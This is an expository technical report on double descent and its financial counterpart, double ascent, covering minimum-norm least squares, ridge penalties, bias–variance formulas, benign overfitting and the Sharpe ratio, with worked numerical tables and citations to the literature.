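# Double ascent: how out-of-sample performance changes as model size passes sample size, and what shrinkage does to the curve

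## What the curve shows and the terms needed to read it

Double ascent is a pattern in how well a statistical model performs on new data as the model grows and its training data stay fixed. Performance improves at first as the analyst adds parameters, collapses when the number of parameters comes close to the number of training observations, and then improves again. Researchers use the name for measures that should be high, especially the Sharpe ratio, a standard score for trading strategies. Measures that should be low, such as prediction error, follow the reverse pattern, the better-known double descent, in which the error falls, rises to a peak and falls again. Both patterns appear when the analyst puts no penalty on large coefficients, and both bear on whether it can ever make sense to fit a model with more parameters than observations.

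Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, gives a clear example of the curve plotted as error. He simulated 100 observations of an outcome that depends on nine inputs through a nonlinear function, plus noise. The signal-to-noise ratio, meaning the variance of the predictable part of the outcome divided by the variance of the noise, was 3. He then fitted models of increasing size, from 10 to 271 parameters, and measured the error of each on 10,000 fresh observations. On the 100 training observations, the error reached zero at 100 parameters and stayed there. On the fresh observations, it rose to around 2,000 near that size and fell again as he added more parameters. The initial improvement is barely visible here because the fits began to worsen almost at once. With other data it can last much longer.

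### Test error, bias and variance

In this report, n is the number of training observations (the sample size) and p is the number of fitted parameters (the model size). The size ratio γ is p divided by n. Finance researchers write T for n, P for p and c for γ, and they call c "complexity". In a linear regression, the forecast for a new case is a weighted sum of p input values, and the weights, or coefficients, are the parameters. An analyst can also create inputs by passing a few raw variables through many fixed random nonlinear functions. These random features let the analyst set p at any value without collecting new data.

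Test error is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome on data not used in fitting (for classification, the share of wrong labels). Part of it comes from noise that no model can predict, and the rest is excess risk, which equals squared bias plus variance. If the same model were fitted to many training sets of the same size, bias would be the gap between the truth and the average forecast, and variance would measure how widely the forecasts scatter around that average. A model with few parameters tends to have a large bias, because it cannot express the true relation, and a small variance. Adding parameters usually lowers the bias and raises the variance.

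Textbooks derive from that trade-off a U-shaped curve of test error against model size, with a "sweet spot" at the bottom. They usually conclude that a model with zero training error will do badly on new data. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) extends the curve to larger models. It matches the textbook curve up to the size at which the model first fits the training data exactly. Past that size, test error falls again, and in the paper's experiments it typically ended up below the bottom of the U.

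### Many exact fits

Least squares minimizes the sum of squared training errors. Its coefficients are (X'X)^(-1) X'y, where X is the table of inputs, with n rows for the observations and p columns for the parameters, X' is X with rows and columns swapped, and y is the column of outcomes. As p approaches n from below, X'X comes close to having no inverse because some combinations of the inputs barely vary in the training data. The formula in effect divides by that small variation, so ordinary noise in the outcomes produces huge coefficients. At p = n, the interpolation threshold, there are as many unknowns as equations, and the fit passes through every training point.

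Above the threshold the formula breaks down, because infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly. One observation and two parameters are enough to see it. Suppose the single training case has inputs 1 and 2 and outcome 5. Any pair of coefficients b1 and b2 with b1 + 2·b2 = 5 reproduces it exactly. Four such pairs:

| b1, b2 | Forecast for the training case | Sum of squared coefficients | Forecast for a new case with inputs 3 and 1 |
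|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0 | 5 | 25 | 15 |
| 3, 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 1, 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −1, 3 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

These four fit the training data equally well, but their forecasts for the new case run from 0 to 15, so the choice of exact fit matters. The standard choice is the minimum-norm fit, the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which here is (1, 2). Every exact fit has the form (1 + 2t, 2 − t) for some number t, and its sum of squares is 5 + 5t², which is smallest at t = 0. For any p and n, the minimum-norm fit is a combination of only the training inputs (here it is the input vector itself). Every other exact fit adds a component at right angles to those inputs, which leaves the training forecasts unchanged but increases the sum of squares. Gradient descent, the step-by-step method behind most neural-network training, also reaches the minimum-norm fit in a linear model if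 it starts from zero coefficients. Hastie explains that each step moves the coefficients along the training inputs, so the extra component never appears.

The smallest exact fit can be wrong. If the true coefficients were (5, 0), the minimum-norm forecast for the new case would be 5 when it should be 15. The training data give no information about the part of the true coefficient vector at right angles to the training inputs. The minimum-norm fit sets that part to zero, which adds bias.

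In exchange, the coefficients become smaller. Take the smallest possible threshold, p = n = 1, and suppose the outcome is pure noise, so the true coefficient is 0. If the one training case has input 0.1 and outcome 1, the exact fit has a coefficient of 10, and the forecast for a new case with input 1 is 10. Now add a second useless input whose value in the training case is 1. The minimum-norm coefficients are about 0.10 and 0.99, and the forecast for a new case with both inputs equal to 1 is about 1.1, which is still wrong but much closer to 0. Once p has passed n, adding inputs can never increase the norm of the minimum-norm fit, because giving the new inputs coefficients of zero would still fit the training data exactly. Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to this effect, because a larger model contains more exact fits and its minimum-norm fit is smaller and smoother. This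 helps on new data only if small coefficients suit the problem, which depends on the data.

### The ridge penalty

Ridge regression, which the statisticians Hoerl and Kennard proposed in 1970, deals with large coefficients directly. It minimises the average squared training error plus λ times the sum of squared coefficients, where λ is the ridge penalty. The solution is

(X'X/n + λI)^(-1) X'y/n,

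where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding λ to the diagonal means that the formula never divides by anything smaller than λ, so it works at every model size, including p = n and beyond.

In the toy case with inputs 1 and 2, the ridge coefficients are (1, 2) multiplied by 5/(5 + λ). With λ = 5 they are (0.5, 1), and the forecast for the training case drops from 5 to 2.5, so the fit is no longer exact. As λ goes to zero, the coefficients approach (1, 2), the minimum-norm fit, which is why researchers also call that fit "ridgeless". Finance researchers write z for λ, and Hastie leaves out the division by n, so his penalty is n times as large for the same fit.

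A larger penalty pulls the coefficients toward zero, which raises the bias and lowers the variance. The tuned penalty is the one with the lowest expected test error at a given model size. In Hastie's simulation the tuned ridge curve is fairly flat, with its minimum at around 20 parameters and no spike at 100. In a simulation, the analyst can find the tuned penalty exactly because they know the true function. With real data they have to estimate the penalty, for instance by cross-validation, that is, fitting on part of the training data and checking the forecasts on the rest.

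### From forecast error to the Sharpe ratio

An investor cares about forecast error only as far as it affects profit and risk. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average excess return (its return above that of a riskless asset) divided by the standard deviation of its returns. A market-timing strategy uses a forecast to move in and out of a single asset, such as the whole stock market. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022) studies the simplest version, where each month's position equals the forecast return. If the forecast is 0.02 and the market then returns 0.05, the strategy earns 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. A negative forecast means a short position, which gains when the market falls.

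Kelly and colleagues compute the Sharpe ratio by dividing the average return by the square root of the average squared return, instead of by the standard deviation. This turns a conventional ratio S into S/√(1 + S²), so 0.1 becomes about 0.0995. The ranking of strategies and the shape of the curve stay the same.

A high test error does not by itself imply a low Sharpe ratio, because squared error depends on the scale of the forecasts and the Sharpe ratio does not. Doubling every forecast doubles both the timing strategy's average return and its standard deviation, so their ratio stays the same. For example, if a model has one input and its coefficient has the right sign but is ten times too large, its test error is very high, but its timing strategy has the same Sharpe ratio as the true model's.

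Near the interpolation threshold, however, the problem goes beyond scale. The coefficients vary widely from one training set to the next, and so do the strategy's positions. The volatility of its returns rises sharply, and the Sharpe ratio drops toward zero. The ratio recovers on either side of the threshold, so its plot against model size rises, falls and rises again. Kelly and colleagues call this double ascent the "mirror image" of double descent, but the resemblance is loose. Without a penalty, the expected squared error grows without limit at the threshold, whereas in their theory the strategy's expected return stays positive and its Sharpe ratio never falls below zero.

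### Varying the sample size or the training time

Test error can also follow such a curve when quantities other than model size change. If the model is fixed and the training set grows, test error can peak where n is close to p, so for a while extra data make the forecasts worse. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) describes how test error can also peak during the training of a single neural network, close to when training error reaches zero, and then fall as training continues.

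The sample-size and model-size curves are closely related because the ratio γ passes through 1 in both, but a larger sample also adds information, while a larger model does not. Training time changes neither p nor n, so its effect needs a separate explanation. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, uses the labels "model-wise" and "epoch-wise" double descent for the model-size and training-time cases (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and warns against confusing either with a peak in the sample-size curve.

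### Where the names come from

The phenomenon was observed about thirty years before it was named. Vallet, Cailton and Refregier (1989), in *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning*, noticed that the minimum-norm fit could classify its training examples very well and new ones poorly. They linked this to the spread of the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix, which measure how much the inputs vary in each direction. In another paper that year, they showed the peak on artificial data, with sample size on the horizontal axis. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the later work. In 1990 the physicist Manfred Opper and co-authors gave the first theory, proving that in certain settings, for very large models, the minimum-norm fit improves as soon as the ratio of n to p moves away from 1.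 In 2000 the pattern recognition researcher Robert Duin published the first curves on real data with the number of features on the horizontal axis.

Pattern-recognition researchers called the effect "peaking". One of their papers, *Regularisation of Linear Classifiers by Adding Redundant Features*, describes how adding useless features to the data reduces the error of a minimum-norm classifier when the sample size is at the peak. The pure-noise example above works the same way, because the second input carries no information but gives the exact fit a smaller norm.

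The name "double descent" comes from Belkin and colleagues. They suggested that earlier statisticians had overlooked the pattern because classical work used a small, fixed set of features, and because richer models nearly always came with some form of shrinkage that hid the peak. Loog and colleagues replied in a letter to the journal that people had not overlooked it, but agreed that the 2019 findings went well beyond the older ones by including neural networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees). Both points seem right, since the older work had the peak and part of the theory for one kind of linear fit, and Belkin and colleagues made the case that the pattern is general. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues against treating double descent as peculiar to neural networks and reproduces it with a linear model on random features.

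Kelly and colleagues brought the term "double ascent" into finance in 2022, and in the same passage called the pattern "an artifact of insufficient shrinkage". Under the assumptions of their theory, the right ridge penalty at each model size removes the hump before the threshold, and the Sharpe ratio keeps rising as the model grows. They named this "permanent ascent". Other finance researchers have since adopted the term "double ascent". *Double Descent in Portfolio Optimization* (2024) uses it for the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio as the number of assets grows. In *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025), the pattern persists when the relation between predictors and returns changes between training and use.

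Classification accuracy, another measure for which higher is better, can follow the same pattern. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports that accuracy rose, fell and rose again as network width increased when some training labels were wrong. With clean labels, the test error kept falling.

A few papers use "ascent" to mean a rise in test error. In *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage, not Overfitting* (2025), "the ascent" is the stretch where error grows with the width of a network, up to the peak. Kim, Sun and Liang (2026), in *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions*, trained networks on 4,000 images of handwritten digits and saw the test error fall for a second time and then climb again at very large widths. They call that last climb "double ascent", though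 in finance the term means an improvement. The climb seems to have come from slow training. For a network with 5,000 hidden units, the test loss was 0.523 after 4,000 epochs and still 0.497 after 100,000. Raising the learning rate (the size of each training step) from 0.001 to 0.01 brought it down to 0.048 within 4,000 epochs.

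## Exact theory for linear regression without a penalty

For the simplest kind of data, a short formula gives the whole curve. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2022) studies an outcome that is a weighted sum of p inputs plus noise of variance σ². The inputs are independent, each with mean zero and variance 1. The list of true coefficients is β, and the sum of their squares is r². For these inputs, r² is also the variance of the predictable part of the outcome, so the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is r²/σ². The excess risk of a fitted model is the squared distance between its coefficients and β. Always predicting zero therefore has an excess risk of r², which is the natural benchmark.

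The formulas describe the limit where n and p both grow while their ratio γ stays fixed. In the paper's simulations, the errors already follow the limiting curves closely at n = 200.

### Why the variance explodes at p = n

Below the threshold, since y equals Xβ plus the noise, the least-squares formula works out to β plus (X'X)^(-1) X' times the noise. The fit has no bias, and all of its error comes from the noise. Averaged over the noise, the error is

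variance = (σ²/n) · trace(S^(-1)), where S = X'X/n.

The trace of S^(-1), where S is the sample covariance matrix of the inputs, is the sum of that inverse's diagonal entries. It equals the sum of 1/s over the eigenvalues s of S, which are the sample variances along separate directions. A direction with a sample variance of 0.01 therefore adds a hundred times as much to the error as a direction with a sample variance of 1.

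In the population, every direction has variance 1. When n is much larger than p, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix are all close to 1 too. They spread out as p approaches n. For large n and p, they fill the range from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)², where γ = p/n, by the Marchenko–Pastur law. The range is 0.086 to 2.9 at γ = 0.5 and 0.0026 to 3.8 at γ = 0.9, and its lower end reaches zero at γ = 1.

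The small eigenvalues and the variance formula both have a geometric explanation. Regressing the column of n training values for one input on the other p − 1 columns leaves a residual with a squared length of about n − p + 1. The reciprocal of this squared length is the input's diagonal entry in (X'X)^(-1). With n = 100 and p = 50, the squared length is about 51. With p = 99 it is about 2, so the data contain almost nothing that separates this input from the others, and its coefficient is mostly noise. Summing the p diagonal entries and multiplying by σ² gives a variance close to σ²p/(n − p), which is σ²γ/(1 − γ).

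Above the threshold, p − n eigenvalues of S are exactly zero. The minimum-norm fit puts no weight on those directions, so the sum runs over the other n. The variance now depends on the rows of the data matrix instead of the columns, specifically on the part of each training observation that is at right angles to the other n − 1. The squared length of that part is about p − n + 1, which grows with every added input. The variance is therefore close to σ²n/(p − n), or σ²/(γ − 1), and falls as the model grows.

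*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives a stylised example of how fragile the fit is at the threshold. Suppose 999 observations in 1,000 dimensions each have length 1,000 and point along different axes. The smallest singular value of X (the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of XX') is then 1,000. Adding one randomly drawn observation reduces it to roughly 0.7 or less. Nearly all of the new observation lies in directions the old ones already cover, so the fit has to reproduce the new outcome using the small part that is left.

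### The curve on both sides of the threshold

Together with the bias, this gives the excess risk:

- for γ below 1: σ²γ/(1 − γ)
- for γ above 1: r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1)

The term r²(1 − 1/γ) is the bias. It arises because the minimum-norm fit sets the part of β orthogonal to the training inputs to zero. The n training inputs span a random n-dimensional subspace of the p-dimensional input space. The projection of β onto this subspace has, on average, a fraction n/p of the squared length of β, and the fit loses the rest.

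The squared length of the fitted coefficients follows a similar curve. It is r² + σ²γ/(1 − γ) below the threshold and r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1) above it, so it too has its peak at γ = 1. For n = 100, σ² = 1 and r² = 4, the formulas give:

| Parameters p | Bias | Variance | Excess risk | Squared length of fitted coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting zero | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
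| 90 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 13.00 |
| 110 | 0.36 | 10.00 | 10.36 | 13.64 |
| 200 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 500 | 3.20 | 0.25 | 3.45 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 3.60 | 0.11 | 3.71 | 0.51 |

Up to p = 100 the error is all variance, and it grows without limit as p approaches 100. Between 110 and 200 parameters the variance drops by 9 while the bias rises by only 1.64, which produces the second descent. Beyond 200 parameters there is little variance left to remove, so the growing bias slowly raises the error back toward 4, because a very large model spreads its coefficients so thinly that it predicts almost zero.

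The split into bias and variance depends on what one averages over. Hastie and colleagues hold the training inputs fixed and average over the noise. The previous section also let the inputs vary from one training set to the next, and under that definition part of the bias above the threshold counts as variance. At p = 200, the 2.00 of bias in the table splits into 1.00 of bias and 1.00 of variance due to the inputs, and the total is the same.

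Another way to understand the second descent is to treat the unpenalised fit as a ridge fit in disguise. Han and Xu (2026), in *The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators*, prove that above the threshold the minimum-norm coefficients behave statistically like a ridge estimate in a simpler problem, where the analyst observes each coefficient directly, with noise. The ridge penalty τ in that simpler problem is positive even though the analyst set none. It solves

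n = sum over all directions of s/(s + τ),

where s now stands for the true variance of the inputs along each direction. With equal variances of 1, the equation becomes n = p/(1 + τ), so τ = γ − 1. The hidden penalty is zero at the threshold, 1 at p = 200 and 9 at p = 1,000. On average the fit shrinks each coefficient to 1/(1 + τ) of its true value, which is a half at p = 200 and a tenth at p = 1,000. So adding inputs past the threshold has much the same effect as raising a penalty, and in this model it eventually shrinks far too much.

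*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2020) derives the exact risk for normally distributed inputs at any n and p. The variance is σ²p/(n − p − 1) below the threshold and σ²n/(p − n − 1) above it. In the worked example, the exact excess risk is 10.00 instead of 9.00 at p = 90 and 11.47 instead of 10.36 at p = 110. At the other sizes in the table, the difference is about 0.02 or less. The expected risk is infinite at p = 99, 100 and 101. Any single training set gives a finite error, but the average over training sets diverges because a few of them have an eigenvalue extremely close to zero. A simulation therefore shows a tall spike of finite height, as Hastie's did.

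The formula also shows how much extra data can hurt near the threshold. Nakkiran fixes p at 1,000, with r² = 1 and σ² = 0.01, and varies n. Below 1,000 observations, the excess risk is (1 − n/p)r² + σ²n/(p − n). It falls to a minimum of 0.19 at n = 900, then climbs back to 1.00 at n = 990, because each extra observation lowers the first term by only 0.001 but raises the second by an increasing amount. The risk does not fall back to 0.19 until n is about 1,053, and it keeps falling as n grows further. In his simulations at p = 1,000, the average error over 50 trials matches these predictions closely.

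### When a large model beats predicting zero

If the signal-to-noise ratio is at most 1, the second descent never makes the minimum-norm fit as good as predicting zero. With r² = σ² = 1, for example, the excess risk is 1.50 at γ = 2 and 1.01 at γ = 10, and approaches 1 from above as γ grows.

If the ratio is above 1, the large model beats zero once γ exceeds SNR/(SNR − 1). Its lowest point above the threshold is at

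γ = √SNR/(√SNR − 1),

where the growth in bias exactly offsets the fall in variance. In the worked example SNR is 4, so the large model beats zero from about 133 parameters and is at its best at 200. The excess risk at that point works out to σ²(2√SNR − 1), which is an improvement of σ²(√SNR − 1)² over predicting zero. The improvement vanishes quickly as the ratio falls toward 1.

Weak signals are a problem for small models too. Below the threshold, least squares beats zero only if γ is less than SNR/(SNR + 1). That allows up to 80 parameters in the worked example, but with an SNR of 0.01 and 100 observations even a single parameter is too many. (All of this concerns squared error. The Sharpe ratio ignores the scale of the forecasts, so it can give a different verdict.)

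Even with a strong signal, the best model in this setting is small. The lowest risk above the threshold in the worked example is 3.00, and any model with fewer than 75 parameters does better. This is because the setting holds r² fixed and assumes that the p inputs in the model carry the entire signal, whatever p is. A 10-parameter model therefore leaves out none of the signal and has only 10 coefficients to estimate, so its risk is close to zero. The table has no first descent for the same reason. Each value of p on the curve corresponds to a different data-generating process, so the curve does not show what happens when an analyst adds inputs to a model of one fixed process.

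Below the threshold, the risk is σ²γ/(1 − γ) whatever the correlations between the inputs, as long as no direction has a variance close to zero. Above the threshold, correlation leaves the shape of the curve much the same if β is spread evenly over the high-variance and low-variance directions. Hastie and colleagues find two changes that can make a very large model perform best.

### Features missing from small models

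Suppose that the outcome depends on many inputs and that a model with p parameters includes only some of them. Let m be the part of r² that belongs to the missing inputs. If all inputs are independent, the excess risk becomes

- for γ below 1: m + (m + σ²)γ/(1 − γ)
- for γ above 1: m + (r² − m)(1 − 1/γ) + (m + σ²)/(γ − 1)

The missing signal raises the out-of-sample error in two ways. The forecasts cannot include it, which adds m, and in the training data it acts like noise, which raises the noise variance from σ² to m + σ². Adding inputs reduces m, so increasing the model size past the threshold can now lower the bias as well as the variance.

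How far this goes depends on how quickly m shrinks. Hastie and colleagues let it fall as r²(1 + γ)^(−a), where a larger a means that the first inputs carry more of the signal. With a = 2 and the worked example's numbers, the formula produces a full double descent. The excess risk starts at 4 with no parameters, which amounts to predicting zero, falls to 3.72 at p = 20, climbs to about 20 at p = 90, and then reaches its overall minimum of about 3.38 near p = 300. By p = 1,000 it has risen back to 3.72. With a = 5 a small model does much better, with a risk of about 1.9 near p = 40 against about 3.0 for the best large one. Even with a = 2, the best large model is only modestly better than predicting zero.

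The order in which the analyst adds the inputs matters even more. In their 2020 paper, Belkin and colleagues compare two ways of picking p inputs out of 100, with 40 observations, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. If the analyst picks at random, the model with all 100 inputs is the best, with an excess risk of about 0.63. Under random selection, the full model is best whenever the SNR exceeds D/(D − n − 1), where D is the total number of inputs. Here that threshold is about 1.7 and the SNR is 25. "Prescient" selection instead adds inputs in order of their true importance. If the squared coefficients fall off as 1/j², then by their formula the best model has about 14 inputs and an excess risk of about 0.08. So the case for the largest model depends on the analyst not knowing which inputs matter. Belkin and colleagues describe this as common in machine learning, unlike in scientific work with carefully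 chosen variables.

Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, find a similar pattern when the inputs are waves of different frequencies, picked at random from a fixed set. The risk is again infinite at p = n, and above that threshold it falls until the model includes every wave. By their formulas, this full model has the lowest risk overall when the signal has more total energy than the noise (an SNR above 1), but when the noise has more, the best choice is to include no waves.

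### Features that are noisy views of a few hidden variables

In the models so far, which have independent inputs, the risk eventually approaches that of predicting zero as more inputs are added, unless the inputs run out first. If the inputs all reflect the same few hidden variables, the risk can instead keep falling to a much lower level. Hastie and colleagues assume that the outcome depends on d hidden variables, and that each of the p observed inputs is a weighted sum of those variables plus its own independent noise.

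Suppose each input equals a single hidden variable plus independent noise of variance 1. The average of 10 inputs then measures the hidden variable with an error variance of 0.1, and with 1,000 inputs the error variance falls to 0.001. The best coefficients are small and nearly equal, because the weight should be spread across all the inputs, and the minimum-norm rule favours solutions of this kind.

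Han and Xu's hidden-penalty equation shows how this works with more variables. Take d = 20, n = 400 and p = 2,000, with the signal and noise in each input equally strong. The inputs then have variance 101 along 20 directions, which carry all of the signal, and variance 1 along the other 1,980. Solving the equation gives τ of about 4.2. Along a direction with variance s, the fit keeps a fraction s/(s + τ) of the true coefficient, which is about 96% in the 20 signal directions and 19% in the rest. With independent inputs of equal variance and the same n and p, the fit would keep only 20% along every direction.

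In simulations with d = 20, averaged over 100 runs for each setting, the test error fell steadily as p grew beyond n, in line with the theory. The minimum is at infinite γ. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the best model is small, because the huge model does well by approximating a small regression on the 20 hidden variables. If the analyst could observe those variables, that regression would have 20 parameters for 400 observations, far below the threshold.

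### Benign overfitting

The hidden-variable model suggests a more general question, namely when an exact fit to noisy data can come close to the best possible forecasts. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, answer it for the minimum-norm fit and call the phenomenon benign overfitting. Their conditions concern the variances of the inputs along different directions, ranked from largest to smallest. Overfitting is benign if

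- the total variance over all directions is small compared with n times the largest single variance;
- the number of high-variance directions, k, is small compared with n;
- the remaining low-variance directions are far more numerous than n and have similar variances.

The fit then learns the signal in the few strong directions and hides the noise in the many weak ones, which hardly affect new forecasts. Up to constant factors, the part of the excess risk that comes from noise equals

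σ²(k/n + n/R), where R = (sum of the remaining variances)² / (sum of their squares).

R is an effective count of the weak directions, and it equals their actual number if they all have the same variance. k is the smallest number for which the variances remaining after the k largest add up to at least a constant times n times the largest remaining variance. Bartlett and colleagues prove both an upper and a lower bound, so an exact fit can do well on noisy data only if R is much larger than n.

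For example, take n = 100, with 10 directions of variance 1 and 10,000 directions of variance 0.001. The noise term is σ²(0.1 + 0.01), and the total variance of 20 is well below the sample size of 100. In the worked example with 1,000 equal-variance inputs, k is 0 and R is 1,000, so the noise term is also about 0.1σ², close to the 0.11 in the table. But the total variance there is 1,000, ten times the sample size, and the fit loses 90% of the signal, so its forecasts are poor despite the small noise term.

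These conditions are restrictive if the distribution of the inputs stays fixed while n grows. With infinitely many directions, the k-th variance has to fall off almost exactly like 1/k, with a logarithmic factor that keeps the total finite, and any faster power of k violates the conditions. The conditions are much easier to meet with a finite number of directions that grows faster than n. Even if the variances then decay exponentially, adding a little noise of equal variance to every input makes overfitting benign, as long as the total variance of the noise is small compared with n but not exponentially small.

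*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) gives conditions for benign overfitting that depend on which exact fit is chosen. For the usual minimum-norm fit, when the weak inputs share one variance and carry no signal, the number of signal inputs must be far below n, the number of weak inputs far above n, and the total variance of the weak inputs far below n. The paper proves that similar conditions suffice for many other measures of coefficient size. This matters because popular training methods such as Adam can favour fits that are small by a measure other than the sum of squares.

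The result fails for the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. Earlier work had shown that this fit can overfit benignly when the inputs follow a normal distribution. If the inputs instead take only two values, plus or minus a constant, its excess risk can grow with the sample size n, at least in proportion to σ² log n. In an illustration with 75 observations and 2,000 cosine-shaped inputs, this fit predicted new data clearly worse than the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

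## Exact theory for linear regression with a ridge penalty

Without a penalty, the peak at p = n comes from the directions in which the training inputs barely vary. Ridge regression shrinks the coefficients most in those directions. For the linear model with independent inputs of variance 1, the error has an exact formula for every penalty and model size.

### How the penalty acts on each direction

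Take one of the eigenvector directions of S = X'X/n, with sample variance s and true coefficient b. Least squares estimates b with a noise variance of σ²/(ns), and Hastie shows that ridge regression multiplies this estimate by s/(s + λ). The expected squared error along the direction is then

(λ/(s + λ))² b² + σ²s/(n(s + λ)²).

The first term is bias and the second is variance. As s goes to zero, the least-squares variance σ²/(ns) grows without limit, while the ridge variance rises to a maximum of σ²/(4nλ) at s = λ and then falls to zero.

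The worked example has n = 100, σ² = 1 and r² = 4. At p = 100, the smallest sample variance along any direction is typically around 0.0001, and without a penalty that direction adds about 100 to the excess risk. Setting λ = 0.25 shrinks the estimate along it to 0.04% of its unpenalized value. This removes nearly all the noise but also nearly all the signal, which leaves an error of about r²/p = 0.04 on average. Along a direction with a sample variance of 1, the same penalty shrinks the estimate to 80% of its unpenalized value and reduces the error from 0.010 to 0.008.

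Hastie and colleagues give the sum over all directions for large n and p. It takes a compact form in terms of the hidden penalty τ, under which the fit keeps on average 1/(1 + τ) of each true coefficient. With a ridge penalty,

τ = ½[λ + γ − 1 + √((λ + γ − 1)² + 4λ)]

and

excess risk = (r²τ² + σ²γ)/((1 + τ)² − γ).

At λ = 0, τ is zero below the threshold and γ − 1 above it, and the second formula reduces to the two unpenalised ones.

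At p = n the formula simplifies further. With q = √(1 + 4/λ), the bias is r²/q and the variance is σ²(q − 1)²/(4q). In the worked example this gives:

| λ at p = n = 100 | Bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 4.52 | 4.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 1.14 | 1.76 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 1.79 | 0.17 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 3.38 | 0.01 | 3.39 |

Any positive penalty makes the risk finite, but a tiny one leaves a tall peak. For small λ the variance there is about σ²/(2√λ), so dividing the penalty by 100 makes the peak about ten times as high. A very large penalty pushes the forecasts toward zero and the risk toward r² = 4.

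### The best penalty

Because the inputs have equal true variances, the sample directions bear no relation to β, and b² averages r²/p. The error along one direction becomes (r²λ²/p + σ²s/n)/(s + λ)². Its derivative with respect to λ is

2s(r²λ/p − σ²/n)/(s + λ)³.

The term in the first bracket is zero at

λ* = σ²γ/r²,

whatever s is, so the same penalty is best for every direction at once. It equals γ divided by the signal-to-noise ratio. More parameters or more noise call for a larger penalty, and more data for a smaller one. If the predictors carry no signal at all, the best penalty is infinite and the best forecast is always zero.

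In Bayesian terms, if the true coefficients are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance r²/p, and the noise is normal, then ridge regression with λ* gives the posterior mean of the coefficients. No other method has a lower expected squared error for such coefficients, as *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (2026) notes. The paper adds that tuned ridge can remain optimal when the inputs have unequal variances, if the signal is divided among the variance levels in proportion to the number of directions at each.

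At the tuned penalty the excess risk simplifies to r²τ/(1 + τ). The table compares it with the unpenalised risk.

| Parameters p | Risk, no penalty | Tuned λ* | Risk, tuned | τ, no penalty | τ, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90 | 9.00 | 0.225 | 1.40 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 100 | infinite | 0.25 | 1.56 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 110 | 10.36 | 0.275 | 1.71 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 3.00 | 0.5 | 2.56 | 1 | 1.78 |
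| 500 | 3.45 | 1.25 | 3.38 | 4 | 5.48 |
| 1,000 | 3.71 | 2.5 | 3.69 | 9 | 11.7 |

The ridge penalty removes the peak. It improves out-of-sample performance greatly near p = n and hardly at all at p = 1,000, and the last two columns show why. Near p = n, the unpenalised fit keeps almost all of each coefficient, when the best share is about two thirds. At p = 1,000, it already keeps only a tenth, close to the best share of about 8%.

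Tuning also fixes the weak-signal case. The tuned risk r²τ/(1 + τ) is below r², the risk of predicting zero, at every model size and every positive signal-to-noise ratio. With r² = σ² = 1 and γ = 2, for example, the tuned risk is 0.78, compared with 1.50 without a penalty and 1 for predicting zero.

The tuned risk still rises with p because, as before, the true model grows along with the fitted one, not because of overfitting at the threshold.

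The penalty has to change with the model size to remove the second descent. If λ stays at 0.01, the risk in the worked example still falls from 4.72 at p = 100 to 2.96 at p = 200. By the formula, the variance at a fixed λ peaks at γ = 1 + λ. More generally, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) prove in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* that for any fixed penalty there are noise levels at which the risk falls over some range as γ grows.

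### More observations never hurt a tuned model

The formulas so far describe the limit of large n and p. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, prove a result for every finite n and p. If the inputs are independent and normal with equal variances, the expected test error of ridge regression with the tuned penalty never rises when the training set gains an observation, whatever the true coefficients are.

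The proof uses the eigenvalues e of X'X (which are n times the sample variances). At the tuned penalty, the expected excess risk is the average over training sets of

sum over all p directions of 1/(e/σ² + p/r²).

Each term gets smaller as its eigenvalue grows. Adding one observation to a training set adds a matrix with no negative eigenvalues to X'X, so by Cauchy's interlacing theorem each eigenvalue, ranked by size, grows or stays the same. Every term therefore falls or stays the same. The inequality also holds for the averages over training sets, because each set of n + 1 observations can be paired with the same set minus its last row.

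In an example with two inputs, adding a second observation lowers the risk if the penalty is tuned and raises it if there is no penalty. Let σ² = 1 and r² = 2, and average over all directions of β. The first observation has inputs (1, 0), so the eigenvalues of XᵀX are 1 and 0, and the risk with a tuned penalty is 1/2 + 1 = 1.5. A second observation with inputs (1, 1) changes the eigenvalues to 2.62 and 0.38, and the tuned risk falls to 1.0. Without a penalty, the risk rises from 2 to 3, because the smaller eigenvalue now contributes noise of 1/0.38 = 2.6, whereas the zero eigenvalue contributed only lost signal, which averages 1.

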